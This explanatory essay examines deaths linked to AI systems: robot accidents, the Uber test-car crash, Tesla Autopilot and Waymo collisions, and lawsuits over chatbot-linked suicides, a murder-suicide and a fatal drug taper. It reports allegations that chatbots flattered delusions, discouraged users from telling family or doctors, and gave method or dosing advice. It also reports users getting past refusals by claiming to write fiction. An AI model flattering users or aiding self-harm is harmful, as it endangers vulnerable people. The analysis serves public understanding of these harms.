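In 1979, 25-year-old Robert Williams climbed into a storage rack at a Ford casting plant to help a parts-retrieval robot that seemed to be running too slowly. The one-ton machine kept moving, hit his head and killed him (Schneier and Ottenheimer, *Robots Are Already Killing People*, 2023). The robot kept working for half an hour before anyone found him (Layne, *Robot‐related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017*, 2023).

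Kenji Urada died in 1981 at Kawasaki Heavy Industries, when he went to inspect a malfunctioning robot and got in its way. The robot probably continued its programmed movement. Schneier and Ottenheimer quote a legal scholar's explanation that it had determined "the most efficient way to eliminate the threat", which was to push Urada into an adjacent machine. That is almost certainly fanciful, because a robot that cannot detect a person cannot identify him as a threat. Even decades later, Murashov and colleagues noted that most industrial robots are unaware of their surroundings.

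Layne, of the US government's institute for occupational safety and health, found 41 robot-related deaths in the official records of fatal work injuries from 1992 to 2017. Thirty-four involved robots fixed in one place. In 32 cases the robot was moving under its own power when it made contact with the worker. At least 24 people died during maintenance, often while clearing a jam or cleaning a sensor. Cutting the power and locking it off before anyone enters the robot's cage would prevent most such accidents.

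Even this count depends on definitions. The official injury codes had no separate category for robots, so Layne searched the written descriptions for words such as "robot", "driverless" and "exoskeleton" and checked each case by hand. According to the trade magazine EHS Today, the same institute had earlier identified at least 61 deaths between 1992 and 2015, 20 more than Layne found over a longer period. Six years after Williams died, CDC (1985), the US public health agency, described another worker's death as the country's first documented robot fatality.

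Most of the 41 cases appeared to involve traditional industrial robots, which repeat heavy or dangerous tasks inside a cage. These robots don't infer anything from their inputs, so, like the Boeing software, they don't belong in a count of AI deaths. Some of the workers might have lived if the robots had been intelligent enough to recognise a person and stop. Newer robots work alongside people, outside cages, so the older record is a poor guide to how dangerous they will be.

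Schneier and Ottenheimer argue that AI-related robot deaths are no different from these earlier accidents. They are right about prevention, which in both cases depends on open investigation and enforceable standards. But the mechanism can be very different. The robot that killed Williams had no means of detecting him, whereas the car that killed Elaine Herzberg detected her more than five seconds before impact.

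### How a test car killed Elaine Herzberg

Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, where there was no crosswalk, at about 10 p.m. on March 18, 2018. A Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system was approaching at about 44 mph. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The system first detected her with radar and based its later classifications on lidar, which measures distance with laser light.

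| Seconds before impact | Software's classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction of her path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and unknown object | Alternately along the neighbouring lane and stationary |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
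| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the neighbouring lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

Whenever Uber's software reclassified the woman walking steadily across the road, it discarded its record of where she had been. It therefore treated her as a series of new objects, most of them standing still or travelling alongside the car. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to allow for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

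At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software planned to steer around her. By 1.2 seconds, that was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared, about three quarters of what the car could manage on that road. To prevent violent braking for false alarms, it had also programmed a one-second pause, called "action suppression", before any emergency response. The pause gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the driver time to take over, but the software didn't warn the driver when the pause began.

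The pause ended 0.2 seconds before impact. If the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software was designed to sound an alarm and slow the car gradually rather than brake as hard as possible to reduce the force of the impact. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

Uber's limits on braking would not have mattered if the software had predicted Herzberg's path correctly. By a rough calculation, a car travelling at 44 mph could have stopped within those limits in a little over 40 metres. Herzberg was about 107 metres away when radar first detected her, and nearly 50 metres away 2.5 seconds before impact. The prediction failure was decisive, and the rule against hard braking then removed the last chance to make the collision less severe.

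Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact to under 10 mph in the other three. Although Volvo had an interest in that result and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, the margin is large.

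The safety driver, the remaining safeguard, spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking down towards the bottom of the centre console. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes. The final time, she looked down six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She told investigators that her personal phone was in her bag and that she had been attending to the car's tablet. But the tablet recorded no interaction from her, and her account with a video service was streaming a television show throughout the trip. The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. In a test on the same road at the same hour, a police officer could see a stand-in for Herzberg from 637 feet (194 metres) away.

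Uber had made such inattention more likely to go unnoticed. In autumn 2017 it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one. It had cameras facing the drivers but reviewed the recordings only occasionally. In under a year, those reviews had caught 18 drivers using their phones, and Uber dismissed nine of them. Investigators found no sign that anyone had watched this driver's recordings.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the driver's failure to watch the road while distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Arizona's lax oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing where she did, with drugs in her blood that can impair judgment. The board does not assign blame, and the law bars using its report as evidence in a civil suit for damages.

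Arizona's governor suspended Uber's testing eight days after the crash, and Uber laid off the driver, Rafaela Vasquez, when it closed its Tempe operation. Prosecutors charged Vasquez but not the company. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was punished even though the board had called her inattention a typical effect of automation and changes to the software could also have saved Herzberg. Uber reported that in a simulation of the crash, its September 2018 software braked more than four seconds before impact and avoided her.

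### Tesla's driver assistance

Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving are driver assistance systems, despite their names. More deaths have involved these systems than automated driving systems, and the causes are harder to determine.

On May 7, 2016, a Tesla Model S in Autopilot mode hit a lorry crossing a highway near Williston, Florida, killing the car's driver. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, closed its investigation without finding a pattern of defects, but said this did not mean that no defect existed.

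Eight years later the regulator had far more evidence. The NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) covers 956 crashes between January 2018 and August 2023 in which someone had initially alleged that Autopilot was in use. In 29 of them at least one person died. NHTSA sorted those 29 fatal crashes as follows:

- In 13 crashes, which killed 14 people, the Tesla ran into a vehicle, person or obstacle in its path.
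- One crash involved a test version of Full Self-Driving.
- In seven, Autopilot was not fully engaged or had no connection with the crash.
- In four, another vehicle was at fault.
- In four, investigators could not determine what had happened.

So the regulator attributed fewer than half of the fatal crashes to the pattern that most concerned it. Schneier and Ottenheimer give a figure of more than 40 deaths in which Autopilot was "implicated", which they attribute to official estimates. That figure covers a different period, and an investigation can sharply reduce figures of this kind.

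NHTSA wrote only that foreseeable misuse by drivers "played an apparent role" in the 13 crashes. The closest evidence comes from a larger group of frontal crashes, most of them not fatal. Investigators could measure how long the hazard would have been visible in 109 of these, and in 59 an attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it. Across 135 incidents, 82 per cent of drivers did not brake or braked less than a second before impact. Many had still passed Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA called Tesla an outlier because it combined weak checks with few limits on when the system could operate. It also objected to the name Autopilot, which suggests that the driver is not in control.

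This evidence links Autopilot to the deaths indirectly, through its effect on drivers' attention. A car without driver assistance would not have braked for the obstacle either, so Autopilot's failure to brake does not by itself make it a but-for cause of a death. It is a but-for cause if the driver would have been watching the road without it. That is plausible for many of these crashes, since drivers have good reason to relax after a car has steered itself well for an hour. But people also look at their phones in ordinary cars, and the crash data do not show what a particular driver would have done in one.

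Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023 to strengthen the controls meant to keep drivers attentive. Some of the updated cars then crashed, and NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked.

On April 25, 2019, George McGee drove his Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while bending down to look for a phone he had dropped. He killed Naibel Benavides, who was 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. McGee settled with the plaintiffs. In August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, according to Parameter, a financial news site. The jury decided that the way Tesla designed and rolled out Autopilot helped make McGee's inattention possible, according to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*.

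Tesla's share of the compensation was $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for her boyfriend. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter, so most of the $243 million total reflects the jury's view of Tesla's conduct rather than the size of the loss. Tesla had turned down a $60 million settlement before the trial. Electrek (2026) called the verdict the first major win for plaintiffs in a wrongful-death case over Autopilot.

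In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict. Tesla's appeal was listed as pending when business groups filed a brief against the verdict that July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026). The jury found that Autopilot was a legal cause of a death, but a higher court may still reverse the verdict. The 33 per cent is a share of responsibility for that death, which should still count as one death in any total.

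The death of a 71-year-old man in Vallejo, California, shows how little a first report can establish. He was crossing Interstate 80 on foot at about 2:35 a.m. when a Tesla hit him, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Self-driving Tesla hits and kills 71-year-old pedestrian on California freeway*. The driver told police that the car was in full self-driving mode. According to a preliminary police review of the dashboard video, the man walked from the right shoulder into the path of the car, which was travelling at about 70 mph. The brakes came on and the car veered left, but its front right side struck him. A second vehicle then appears to have hit him as he lay in the road, and its driver did not stop.

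The driver, who might have reason to blame the software, said the system was engaged. Even if it was, the video alone does not show whether the car or the driver braked. A car at 70 mph covers about 31 metres a second, so perhaps neither could have avoided him. The second vehicle may also have contributed to his death. Until investigators have the car's data and a medical finding, the case should be listed as a death with alleged AI involvement.

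### Waymo's three fatal collisions

Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs driverless taxis. By late August 2026 its cars had been in three fatal collisions, and police had not considered the cars at fault in any of them, according to Westword, a Denver news outlet. In two of the collisions, a human driver ran into the back of an empty Waymo, one stopped in traffic and the other slowing to turn into a car park.

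The third death occurred in Dallas on August 7, 2026. According to police, as reported in FOX 4's *Pedestrian struck by 2 vehicles, including Waymo*, a man was crossing outside a crosswalk when a car hit him and pushed him into a Waymo coming the other way. Alvarez (2026) reported in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* that the man was thrown into the Waymo's path and, citing information the company released, that the Waymo was empty and had slowed down. Westword reported that he hit the side of the Waymo. In FOX 4's headline the Waymo struck the pedestrian, but in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) the pedestrian hit the Waymo.

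These details affect what the Waymo could have done. If the man landed in front of it, earlier braking might have reduced the second impact. If he hit its side, braking would probably have made little difference. It is also unclear which impact killed him. In all the accounts, a human driver hit him first, and an ordinary car in the Waymo's lane might well have hit him too. The Waymo was involved in his death, but the case for calling it a cause is weak.

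Police assign fault according to traffic rules, which can miss a self-driving car's part in causing a crash. In Denver on August 27, 2026, a driver ran into a stopped car and pushed it into a Waymo. Both drivers said the Waymo had stopped suddenly for no apparent reason, while the company said it had stopped for a pedestrian. Police cited the driver behind for following too closely. Nobody was seriously hurt, but the same rule would apply in a fatal crash. If automated cars stopped more abruptly than human drivers do, they could cause additional crashes for which police would blame someone else. Uber's self-driving test cars were involved in 37 crashes and incidents before Herzberg's death, and in 25 of them another vehicle hit the test car from behind. Careless human drivers may be the only reason, but confirming that would require a comparison of crash rates.

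The NTSB's *Automated Driving Systems Investigations*, last updated in April 2026, lists only one fatal crash, Herzberg's. The board investigates only some crashes, so other companies' driverless cars may have killed people in crashes that are not on its list. Two investigations of Waymo were still open. One was into a collision with a nine-year-old girl near a school in Santa Monica on January 23, 2026. She had run into the road between two stopped vehicles. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph, and she had minor injuries, according to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

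Waymo said its car had braked to under 6 mph before contact. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo under scrutiny after hitting child near Santa Monica elementary school* (2026) reports Waymo's claim that, according to its own peer-reviewed model, a fully attentive human would have hit the girl at about 14 mph. The comparison is a reasonable test of reaction time, but it starts the human driver at the same speed as the Waymo. A careful driver might have been going more slowly before the girl appeared, because there were other children, a crossing guard and double-parked cars nearby.

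### Whether automated driving saves lives

Replacing human drivers could prevent many more deaths than it causes. The best independent evidence comes from *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research organisation that insurers fund. It covers crashes from 2021 to 2024. Per mile, Waymo's driverless cars were in 68 per cent fewer crashes of the kind people typically report to the police than human drivers were, and 81 per cent fewer crashes with injuries.

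The two sets of crashes were hard to compare because companies had to report even trivial damage, such as a car scraping its underside, while about half of all crashes by human drivers go unreported. The researchers removed duplicates and cases in which the automation was off, which left 736 crashes across several companies. They then kept only those in which they judged that a reasonable person would have called the police. A crash in which an airbag inflated counted, for example, but one in which someone complained of pain and then left did not. This left 22 per cent of the crashes, of which only 64 involved a Waymo operating without a human driver, over about 50 million miles.

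The result is fairly robust to those judgments. A reduction of 68 per cent means human drivers would have had about 200 such crashes over the same distance. If the researchers had missed half of Waymo's reportable crashes, the true number would be 128, still 36 per cent below the human figure.

The differences between cities are a stronger reason for caution. Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix and 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles, but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, though the sample was small. An average over these cities may not hold in one with different roads and weather, such as Denver, where Waymo plans to launch by the end of 2026.

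Westword mentions a peer-reviewed study in which Waymo also found that its cars had a significantly lower crash rate than human drivers. Peer review makes the study more credible, but Waymo chose the data and the comparison, so the independent result is stronger evidence.

This evidence does not yet compare deaths. Human drivers in the United States are involved in a little over one death per 100 million miles, so 50 million miles of average human driving would produce about 0.6 deaths. A few years without a death would therefore be unsurprising even if self-driving cars were no safer than human drivers. It would take hundreds of millions of miles without a death to show that they were safer.

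Fewer injury crashes probably mean fewer deaths, since the same mistakes often lead to both. But deaths may not fall by the same proportion. Fatal crashes tend to happen at higher speeds, and a rare failure like the one that killed Herzberg could add deaths without much affecting the total number of crashes. Every Volvo in Uber's test fleet ran the same software as the one that hit her, so they all had the same flaw. Empty cars, on the other hand, lower the deaths per mile without making the driving any safer for people outside, because they have no passengers who could die. All three Waymos in the fatal collisions were unoccupied.

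Waymo's results do not apply to driver assistance, which relies on a human's attention, so it needs a separate assessment. Even its crash rate is uncertain, because Tesla receives automatic crash data mostly when an airbag or a similar device is triggered, and NHTSA notes that airbags inflate in only 18 per cent of the crashes that police record. NHTSA also found crashes with Autopilot engaged that Tesla's data system had not reported to the company.

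Better reporting would settle much of this. Companies must report their crashes, but not how far their cars have driven or whether a human was supervising. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and it was the only company for which the IIHS could calculate a crash rate. With mileage from every operator, researchers could compare deaths on similar roads, at similar hours and in similar weather. They would have to count every fatal collision for both self-driving cars and human drivers, whoever was at fault. Waymo's total would then include all three of its fatal collisions, because the usual figures for human drivers also include people who were stationary when somebody hit them. A billion driverless miles would be enough to detect a large difference, since human driving leads to about 12 deaths over that distance on average. Serious injuries are more common, so comparing them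 could give an answer sooner.

For driver assistance, researchers would need to know how many miles people drive with the system on and off. Even then, comparing the two could mislead, because people tend to switch it on where driving is easy. A company could avoid this problem by releasing the feature to randomly chosen cars several months before the rest. If the cars that got it first were involved in fewer deaths and serious injuries over all their miles, with the system on or off, the feature would be the most likely reason.

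## Deaths linked to chatbots

It is hard to establish whether a chatbot caused a death, because a person nearly always acts between the last message and the death. The transcript can be even more detailed than the wreckage and data log that investigators often use to work out what a car did in a crash, but it doesn't show what the person would have done without the chatbot. Most of what the public knows about these deaths comes from lawsuits by bereaved families, and the companies contest much of it.

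Families and prosecutors describe four main ways a chatbot can contribute to a death. It may encourage a suicidal person, affirm a delusion that leads to a killing, give harmful medical advice, or supply information to someone planning an attack. The death of Thongbue Wongbandue, a cognitively impaired 76-year-old, fits none of these. In March 2025 he set out to meet a Meta chatbot that had invited him to visit, and he fell while hurrying to catch a train. He would not have made the trip without the invitation, so it was a but-for cause of his death, though a court might still treat the fall as an accident.

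### Suicide after long conversations

In an early case, a Belgian man in his thirties took his own life in 2023 after six weeks of conversation with Eliza, a chatbot on an app called Chai. He had become extremely anxious about climate change. According to press reports based on chat logs from his widow, Eliza encouraged his belief that he could give his life in exchange for AI saving the planet, and told him they would live together in paradise. His widow said that without these conversations he would still be alive. Chai's founder acknowledged the death and said the company was making the chatbot safer, partly by adding helpful text below risky topics. A journalist who tried the new version still got harmful answers.

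Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, a platform on which people talk to fictional characters. Her suit alleged that he had become intensely attached to one of these characters and increasingly isolated. It also alleged that after he expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot told him to "come home to me as soon as possible ...". That line is harmless in a romantic role-play, but a boy who had been talking about suicide could take "come home" to mean dying. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that Character.AI argued that the US Constitution protects its chatbot's output as speech that users have a right to receive. That defence doesn't address whether the conversations contributed to his death.

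The best-known case is that of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died in April 2025. By his parents' account, he began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. At first it encouraged him to think positively. From January it gave him information about methods, and it later discouraged him from telling his mother how he felt. The parents claim that OpenAI's monitoring software repeatedly flagged his messages and that nobody acted. They also claim that before the company released GPT-4o, the model he used, it had removed a safeguard that automatically ended such conversations.

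OpenAI called the death devastating but denied responsibility. Its answer to the lawsuit, in November 2025, made several points:

- Adam had had recurring suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT.
- He had said that he got detailed information from other sources, including another AI platform.
- He had told ChatGPT that he had reached out to people he trusted and that they had ignored him.
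- He got around its warnings by pretending that his questions were about a fictional character, and he broke the terms of use.
- ChatGPT directed him to crisis services and trusted people more than 100 times.

The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Shafaq News, *Chatbot suicide suit*).

Both sides could be describing the same transcript accurately. A chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and, in other messages, make a boy less likely to call it. Adam's history makes it less likely that his suicidal thoughts began with ChatGPT, but it doesn't show that he would have died that April even without ChatGPT. If OpenAI's software did flag his messages, the company had more reason to intervene with him than with an ordinary user.

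OpenAI's argument from history would not work in the case of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon who died in April 2026. His family says he had no mental health problems and for nearly three years used ChatGPT only occasionally, for homework and hobbies (LBCI, *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib*, 2026). In January 2026 he began asking it about Stoicism. The family alleges that over three months ChatGPT steered him towards nihilism and presented suicide in a harmful way. On March 30 he asked it directly about ending his life, and he died 23 days later.

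The family says that police investigators identified these conversations as a contributing factor. In a press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), the family's lawyers describe the finding more modestly, saying that the police found no family or emotional cause. Failing to find another cause is much weaker evidence than identifying this one, especially since teenagers often hide their distress from their families.

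### Killing during a delusion

Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology executive in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in August 2025. Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* describes a complaint from his estate, according to which he had divorced in 2018 and had struggled with alcohol. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that someone had implanted computer chips in his brain and that he had uncovered a conspiracy to fake an alien invasion. ChatGPT allegedly later told him that his friends were trying to kill him, and that his mother was spying on him and had already tried to kill him.

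The complaint alleges that the deaths "would not have occurred but for Mr. Soelberg's 'relationship' with ChatGPT". It also says that he was "more than ready to believe" in the delusional world ChatGPT created, an admission that could help OpenAI. People with paranoid delusions sometimes kill relatives without any chatbot involved. The order of the messages could be important evidence because it could show whether ChatGPT reinforced a belief Soelberg had already expressed, by agreeing that his mother was spying on him, or gave him a motive, by first suggesting that she had tried to kill him.

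The estates of Soelberg and his mother, Adams, are suing OpenAI separately, his in federal court and hers in a California state court. OpenAI argued that the federal case should not go ahead because the family was using two courts to recover damages for the same events. Judge Richard Seeborg disagreed in April 2026, reasoning that whether ChatGPT caused Adams's death by encouraging harm to others is a different question from whether it caused Soelberg's by encouraging self-harm.

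In two other cases the delusions were about AI itself. A man in Maine killed his wife in February 2025, and a state forensic psychologist testified that he had been using ChatGPT for up to 14 hours a day and believed she had become part machine. Jonathan Gavalas, 36, died by suicide in October 2025. His father's lawsuit claims that Google's Gemini convinced him he was on a secret mission to free his sentient AI wife, and that he had earlier tried to carry out an attack near Miami's airport that could have killed many people.

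### Harmful medical advice

Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old former software engineer in Seattle, had severe epilepsy. Late in 2025 she learned that Amazon would lay her off, and worried that her anti-seizure drug was affecting her speech and would hurt her in job interviews. In January 2026 she asked ChatGPT about taking less of it. Her parents' lawsuit alleges that GPT-4o drew up a day-by-day schedule that took her from her full dose to nothing in about 25 days, and at times encouraged her not to tell her doctors, according to City News Service's *Parents Sue OpenAI After Daughter Dies During ChatGPT-Advised Drug Taper*. As the dose fell, she described confusion and lost time. The New York Times, which reviewed the chats, found that she expressed concern about the plan at least 158 times.

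She took her last dose around February 10 and died about two days later. The county medical examiner gave the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. According to the complaint, the drug level in her body was about a fifth of the bottom of the usual range. Her neurologist told the newspaper that advising her to stop a drug that was working would have been malpractice. Her parents filed suit on October 27, 2026, alleging that ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*). OpenAI called the case heartbreaking. It said that it had since withdrawn the older model involved, that newer models are better at recognising urgent situations, and that ChatGPT is no substitute for medical care.

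If the allegations are accurate, the causal evidence is stronger here than in the suicides, because much of the causal chain is physical. Sudden death kills roughly one adult with epilepsy in 1,000 each year, including some who take their medicine as prescribed. Even if Wan's illness was so severe that her risk was ten times higher, her chance of dying in any particular week would have been only about 1 in 5,000, so it would be a striking coincidence if she had died that week for an unrelated reason. It is still uncertain whether she would have stopped the drug anyway. She raised the idea herself, but she also voiced doubts 158 times, so she might well have listened to a firm warning.

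A 19-year-old American who died of an overdose in May 2025 had relied on ChatGPT for years for guidance on taking recreational drugs. The chat records show that it sometimes encouraged his drug use.

### Attackers who used a chatbot

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Chat logs show that the man accused of the shooting asked ChatGPT about guns, ammunition and timing, and that it advised him about his weapon shortly before the attack. In May 2026 the widow of one victim, Tiru Chabba, sued OpenAI in federal court. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss three suits over the shooting, arguing that a chatbot isn't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the plaintiffs amended their claims, OpenAI asked again for dismissal in November (Mathur-Ashton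 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

OpenAI's point about factual information is partly persuasive. If a killer could have found the same answer on a manufacturer's website in a minute, the deaths would probably have happened without the chatbot's answer. The plaintiffs' case would be stronger if the questions, taken together, revealed a plan. Each question on its own could have come from a hobbyist, but a person who answered all of them in one conversation might have become alarmed.

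A chatbot's refusal to answer gives limited protection. Before 18-year-old Tristan Roberts murdered his mother in Wales in October 2025, he asked a chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek to compare two weapons. It refused at first, but answered after he claimed to be writing a book about serial killers. He could presumably have made the comparison without help, so the answer may have made little difference to her death. According to OpenAI, Adam Raine used a similar pretence to get around ChatGPT's warnings.

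Before the Tumbler Ridge shooting, which left eight people dead, about a dozen OpenAI employees debated whether to alert the authorities to the suspect's conversations, and some saw signs of a real threat. The company's leaders decided against it, and OpenAI has since changed its rules on when to notify the police. Victims' suits are now before a federal court in California. *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits* (Field, 2026) reports that the company argues it should not be held to the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible violent threats. British Columbia is also suing, according to the Lithuanian news report *DI agentų veikla atsidūrė teisme* (tv3.lt).

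A therapist knows the patient and sees only a few dozen people, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction. If the company reported every violent conversation, the police would have to ignore most of the reports. That is a good argument against a low threshold for reporting, but it is weaker when the company's own staff had already singled out and discussed the case. Since the software detected the danger, a count of deaths caused by AI should probably leave out the Tumbler Ridge deaths, unless the conversations turn out to have encouraged the attack.

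### How a chatbot could make someone worse

Plaintiffs in the lawsuits over suicide and delusion mostly propose the same mechanism, which starts with the chatbot agreeing with the user. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate an answer more highly when it agrees with them. Researchers call the result sycophancy. It does little harm when someone wants an opinion on a poem, but it can be dangerous when someone believes that his mother is poisoning him or that his family would be better off without him.

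The safeguards that should interrupt this can weaken as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI has acknowledged that ChatGPT may correctly suggest a helpline at first but respond less safely after many messages. A plausible reason is that the model bases each reply on the conversation so far, so after hundreds of messages in an intimate or conspiratorial tone, it tends to continue in that tone.

Long conversations also encourage emotional dependence. In their petition, published with San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), the plaintiffs blame this dependence on the chatbot's stored memory of intimate details, human-like mannerisms, tendency to prolong conversations and constant availability. Finally, a user who confides in a chatbot may stop confiding in people. Friends and relatives, who could take the user to a hospital, then have fewer chances to notice that something is wrong.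 The user also has fewer people to talk to and so spends more time with the chatbot.

Each step is plausible, and OpenAI has admitted part of the second. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots*, by Chung, Bernier and Hudon, cites an independent 2025 study in which Moore and colleagues tested leading models. The models often failed to respond appropriately to suicidal prompts and could produce stigmatising or unsafe replies. Such tests cannot show what a suicidal person does after reading a chatbot's reply.

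The mechanism fits the Raine and Soelberg cases well, if the complaints are right. It fits Habib's case less well, because his family says he did not use ChatGPT excessively. In Wan's case, the chatbot's agreement and weak safeguards would be enough to explain the harm, even if she was not emotionally dependent on it.

### What news reports can and cannot show

Chung, Bernier and Hudon published the study cited above in JMIR Mental Health in 2026. They searched Google News for reports of psychiatric crises that followed chatbot use. From 214 articles in English or French, they kept 71, which described 36 separate cases. Two people coded each article. The articles appeared between September 2025 and January 2026, when many of the first lawsuits against OpenAI were in the news.

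Of the 61 articles whose outcome could be classified, 35 reported a suicide and 12 a stay in a psychiatric hospital. Among articles about minors, 19 of 21 described a death, compared with 17 of 35 about adults. These figures count articles rather than people, although the study's abstract calls the 61 articles "cases". If ten newspapers covered one suicide, it counted ten times. The figures reflect which cases editors thought newsworthy more than what usually happens to a distressed person who talks to a chatbot.

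The study is more useful for showing how thin the evidence is. Chat logs or screenshots were the main evidence in 34 of the 61 articles, and police or medical records in only one. More than half of the 71 articles did not report whether the person had a history of mental illness, and only four mentioned an alternative explanation. The conversations usually lasted months in the articles that gave a duration. This is consistent with the proposed mechanism, but an unrelated crisis is also more likely to occur during months of chatbot use than during a shorter period.

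Chung and colleagues also cite a review that pooled several trials and found that mental health chatbots based on generative AI reduced symptoms of depression and anxiety in the short term. But those trials were supervised and did not systematically record harm, so their results may not apply to a teenager who talks to a general-purpose chatbot alone.

### Why individual cases cannot show the net effect

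Worldwide, about 9 people in every 100,000 die by suicide each year. In late 2025 about 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. If they died by suicide at the average rate, the yearly number would be

800,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 72,000

even if chatbots had no effect at all. The true base rate could be somewhat higher or lower, because ChatGPT's users differ from the world's population in age, country and income. The result would still be in the tens of thousands.

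Nearly all of those 72,000 people would have used ChatGPT in the week or so before they died, because they used it every week. Recent use is therefore not evidence that ChatGPT contributed to a death, although the content of the conversations may be.

If ChatGPT raised its users' suicide rate by 5 per cent, there would be 3,600 more deaths a year. If it lowered the rate by 5 per cent, there would be 3,600 fewer. Families could bring the same lawsuits in either case, because a chatbot that helps most suicidal users could still encourage some of them, and the people it helped have no reason to sue. A few dozen cases, however disturbing, therefore cannot show whether suicides have risen or fallen overall. They can still show that a company made a dangerous product when it could have made a safer one. Similarly, if an impurity in a medicine kills a few patients, the maker should remove the impurity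 even if the medicine saves many more.

OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT users, or 1.2 million people, had conversations with signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. If its users died by suicide at the average rate, about 1,400 would die each week. Many of them have probably discussed suicide with ChatGPT, so a transcript of such a conversation isn't in itself evidence that ChatGPT made them worse. But because so many people have these conversations, even a small change in how ChatGPT responds could prevent or cause many deaths.

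OpenAI also estimated that about 0.07 per cent of weekly users, or 560,000 people, showed signs of psychosis or mania. This alone does not show that chatbots cause psychosis, because schizophrenia affects roughly 1 person in 300, which would be more than 2.5 million of ChatGPT's users. Neither estimate measures how many of these people were already ill, or whether talking to ChatGPT left them better or worse.

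### A study that could settle it

The most direct test would be a randomised trial. Researchers would recruit people who do not use chatbots, offer a random half of them free access and help getting started, and use national health records to compare suicides in the two halves.

The difficulty is the number of people such a study would need. By a common rule of thumb, an 80 per cent chance of detecting a change requires about 16 ÷ (p × d²) people in each half, where p is the yearly rate of the outcome and d is the proportional change. With a yearly suicide rate of 0.00009, detecting a 10 per cent change would require 16 ÷ (0.00009 × 0.01), or nearly 18 million people in each half. Suicide attempts are perhaps 20 times as common as suicides. If researchers counted attempts instead, and the records captured them all, they would need about 900,000 people in each half.

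Even that assumes that everyone who gets the offer starts using a chatbot and that nobody else does. If the offer changed the behaviour of only half the people who received it, the measurable effect would also halve, and the trial would need four times as many participants. Only a government or a very large health system could run it.

As with driver assistance, it would be much easier to test whether one version is safer than another. OpenAI could first release a model intended to be safer to randomly chosen users, and ask an independent body to compare hospital treatment for self-harm between them and users of the old model. The study would need legal authority to link accounts to health records, and OpenAI could not ethically keep people on a model it already knew to be more dangerous. The results would not show whether people would be better off using neither model.

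Researchers could also study the effects of changes that companies have already made. In November 2025, Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters. If those conversations were doing much harm, hospital treatment for self-harm should have fallen among 17-year-olds relative to 18-year-olds after that date. Only a minority of teenagers used the platform, and some will have lied about their age, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

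### What the courts have decided

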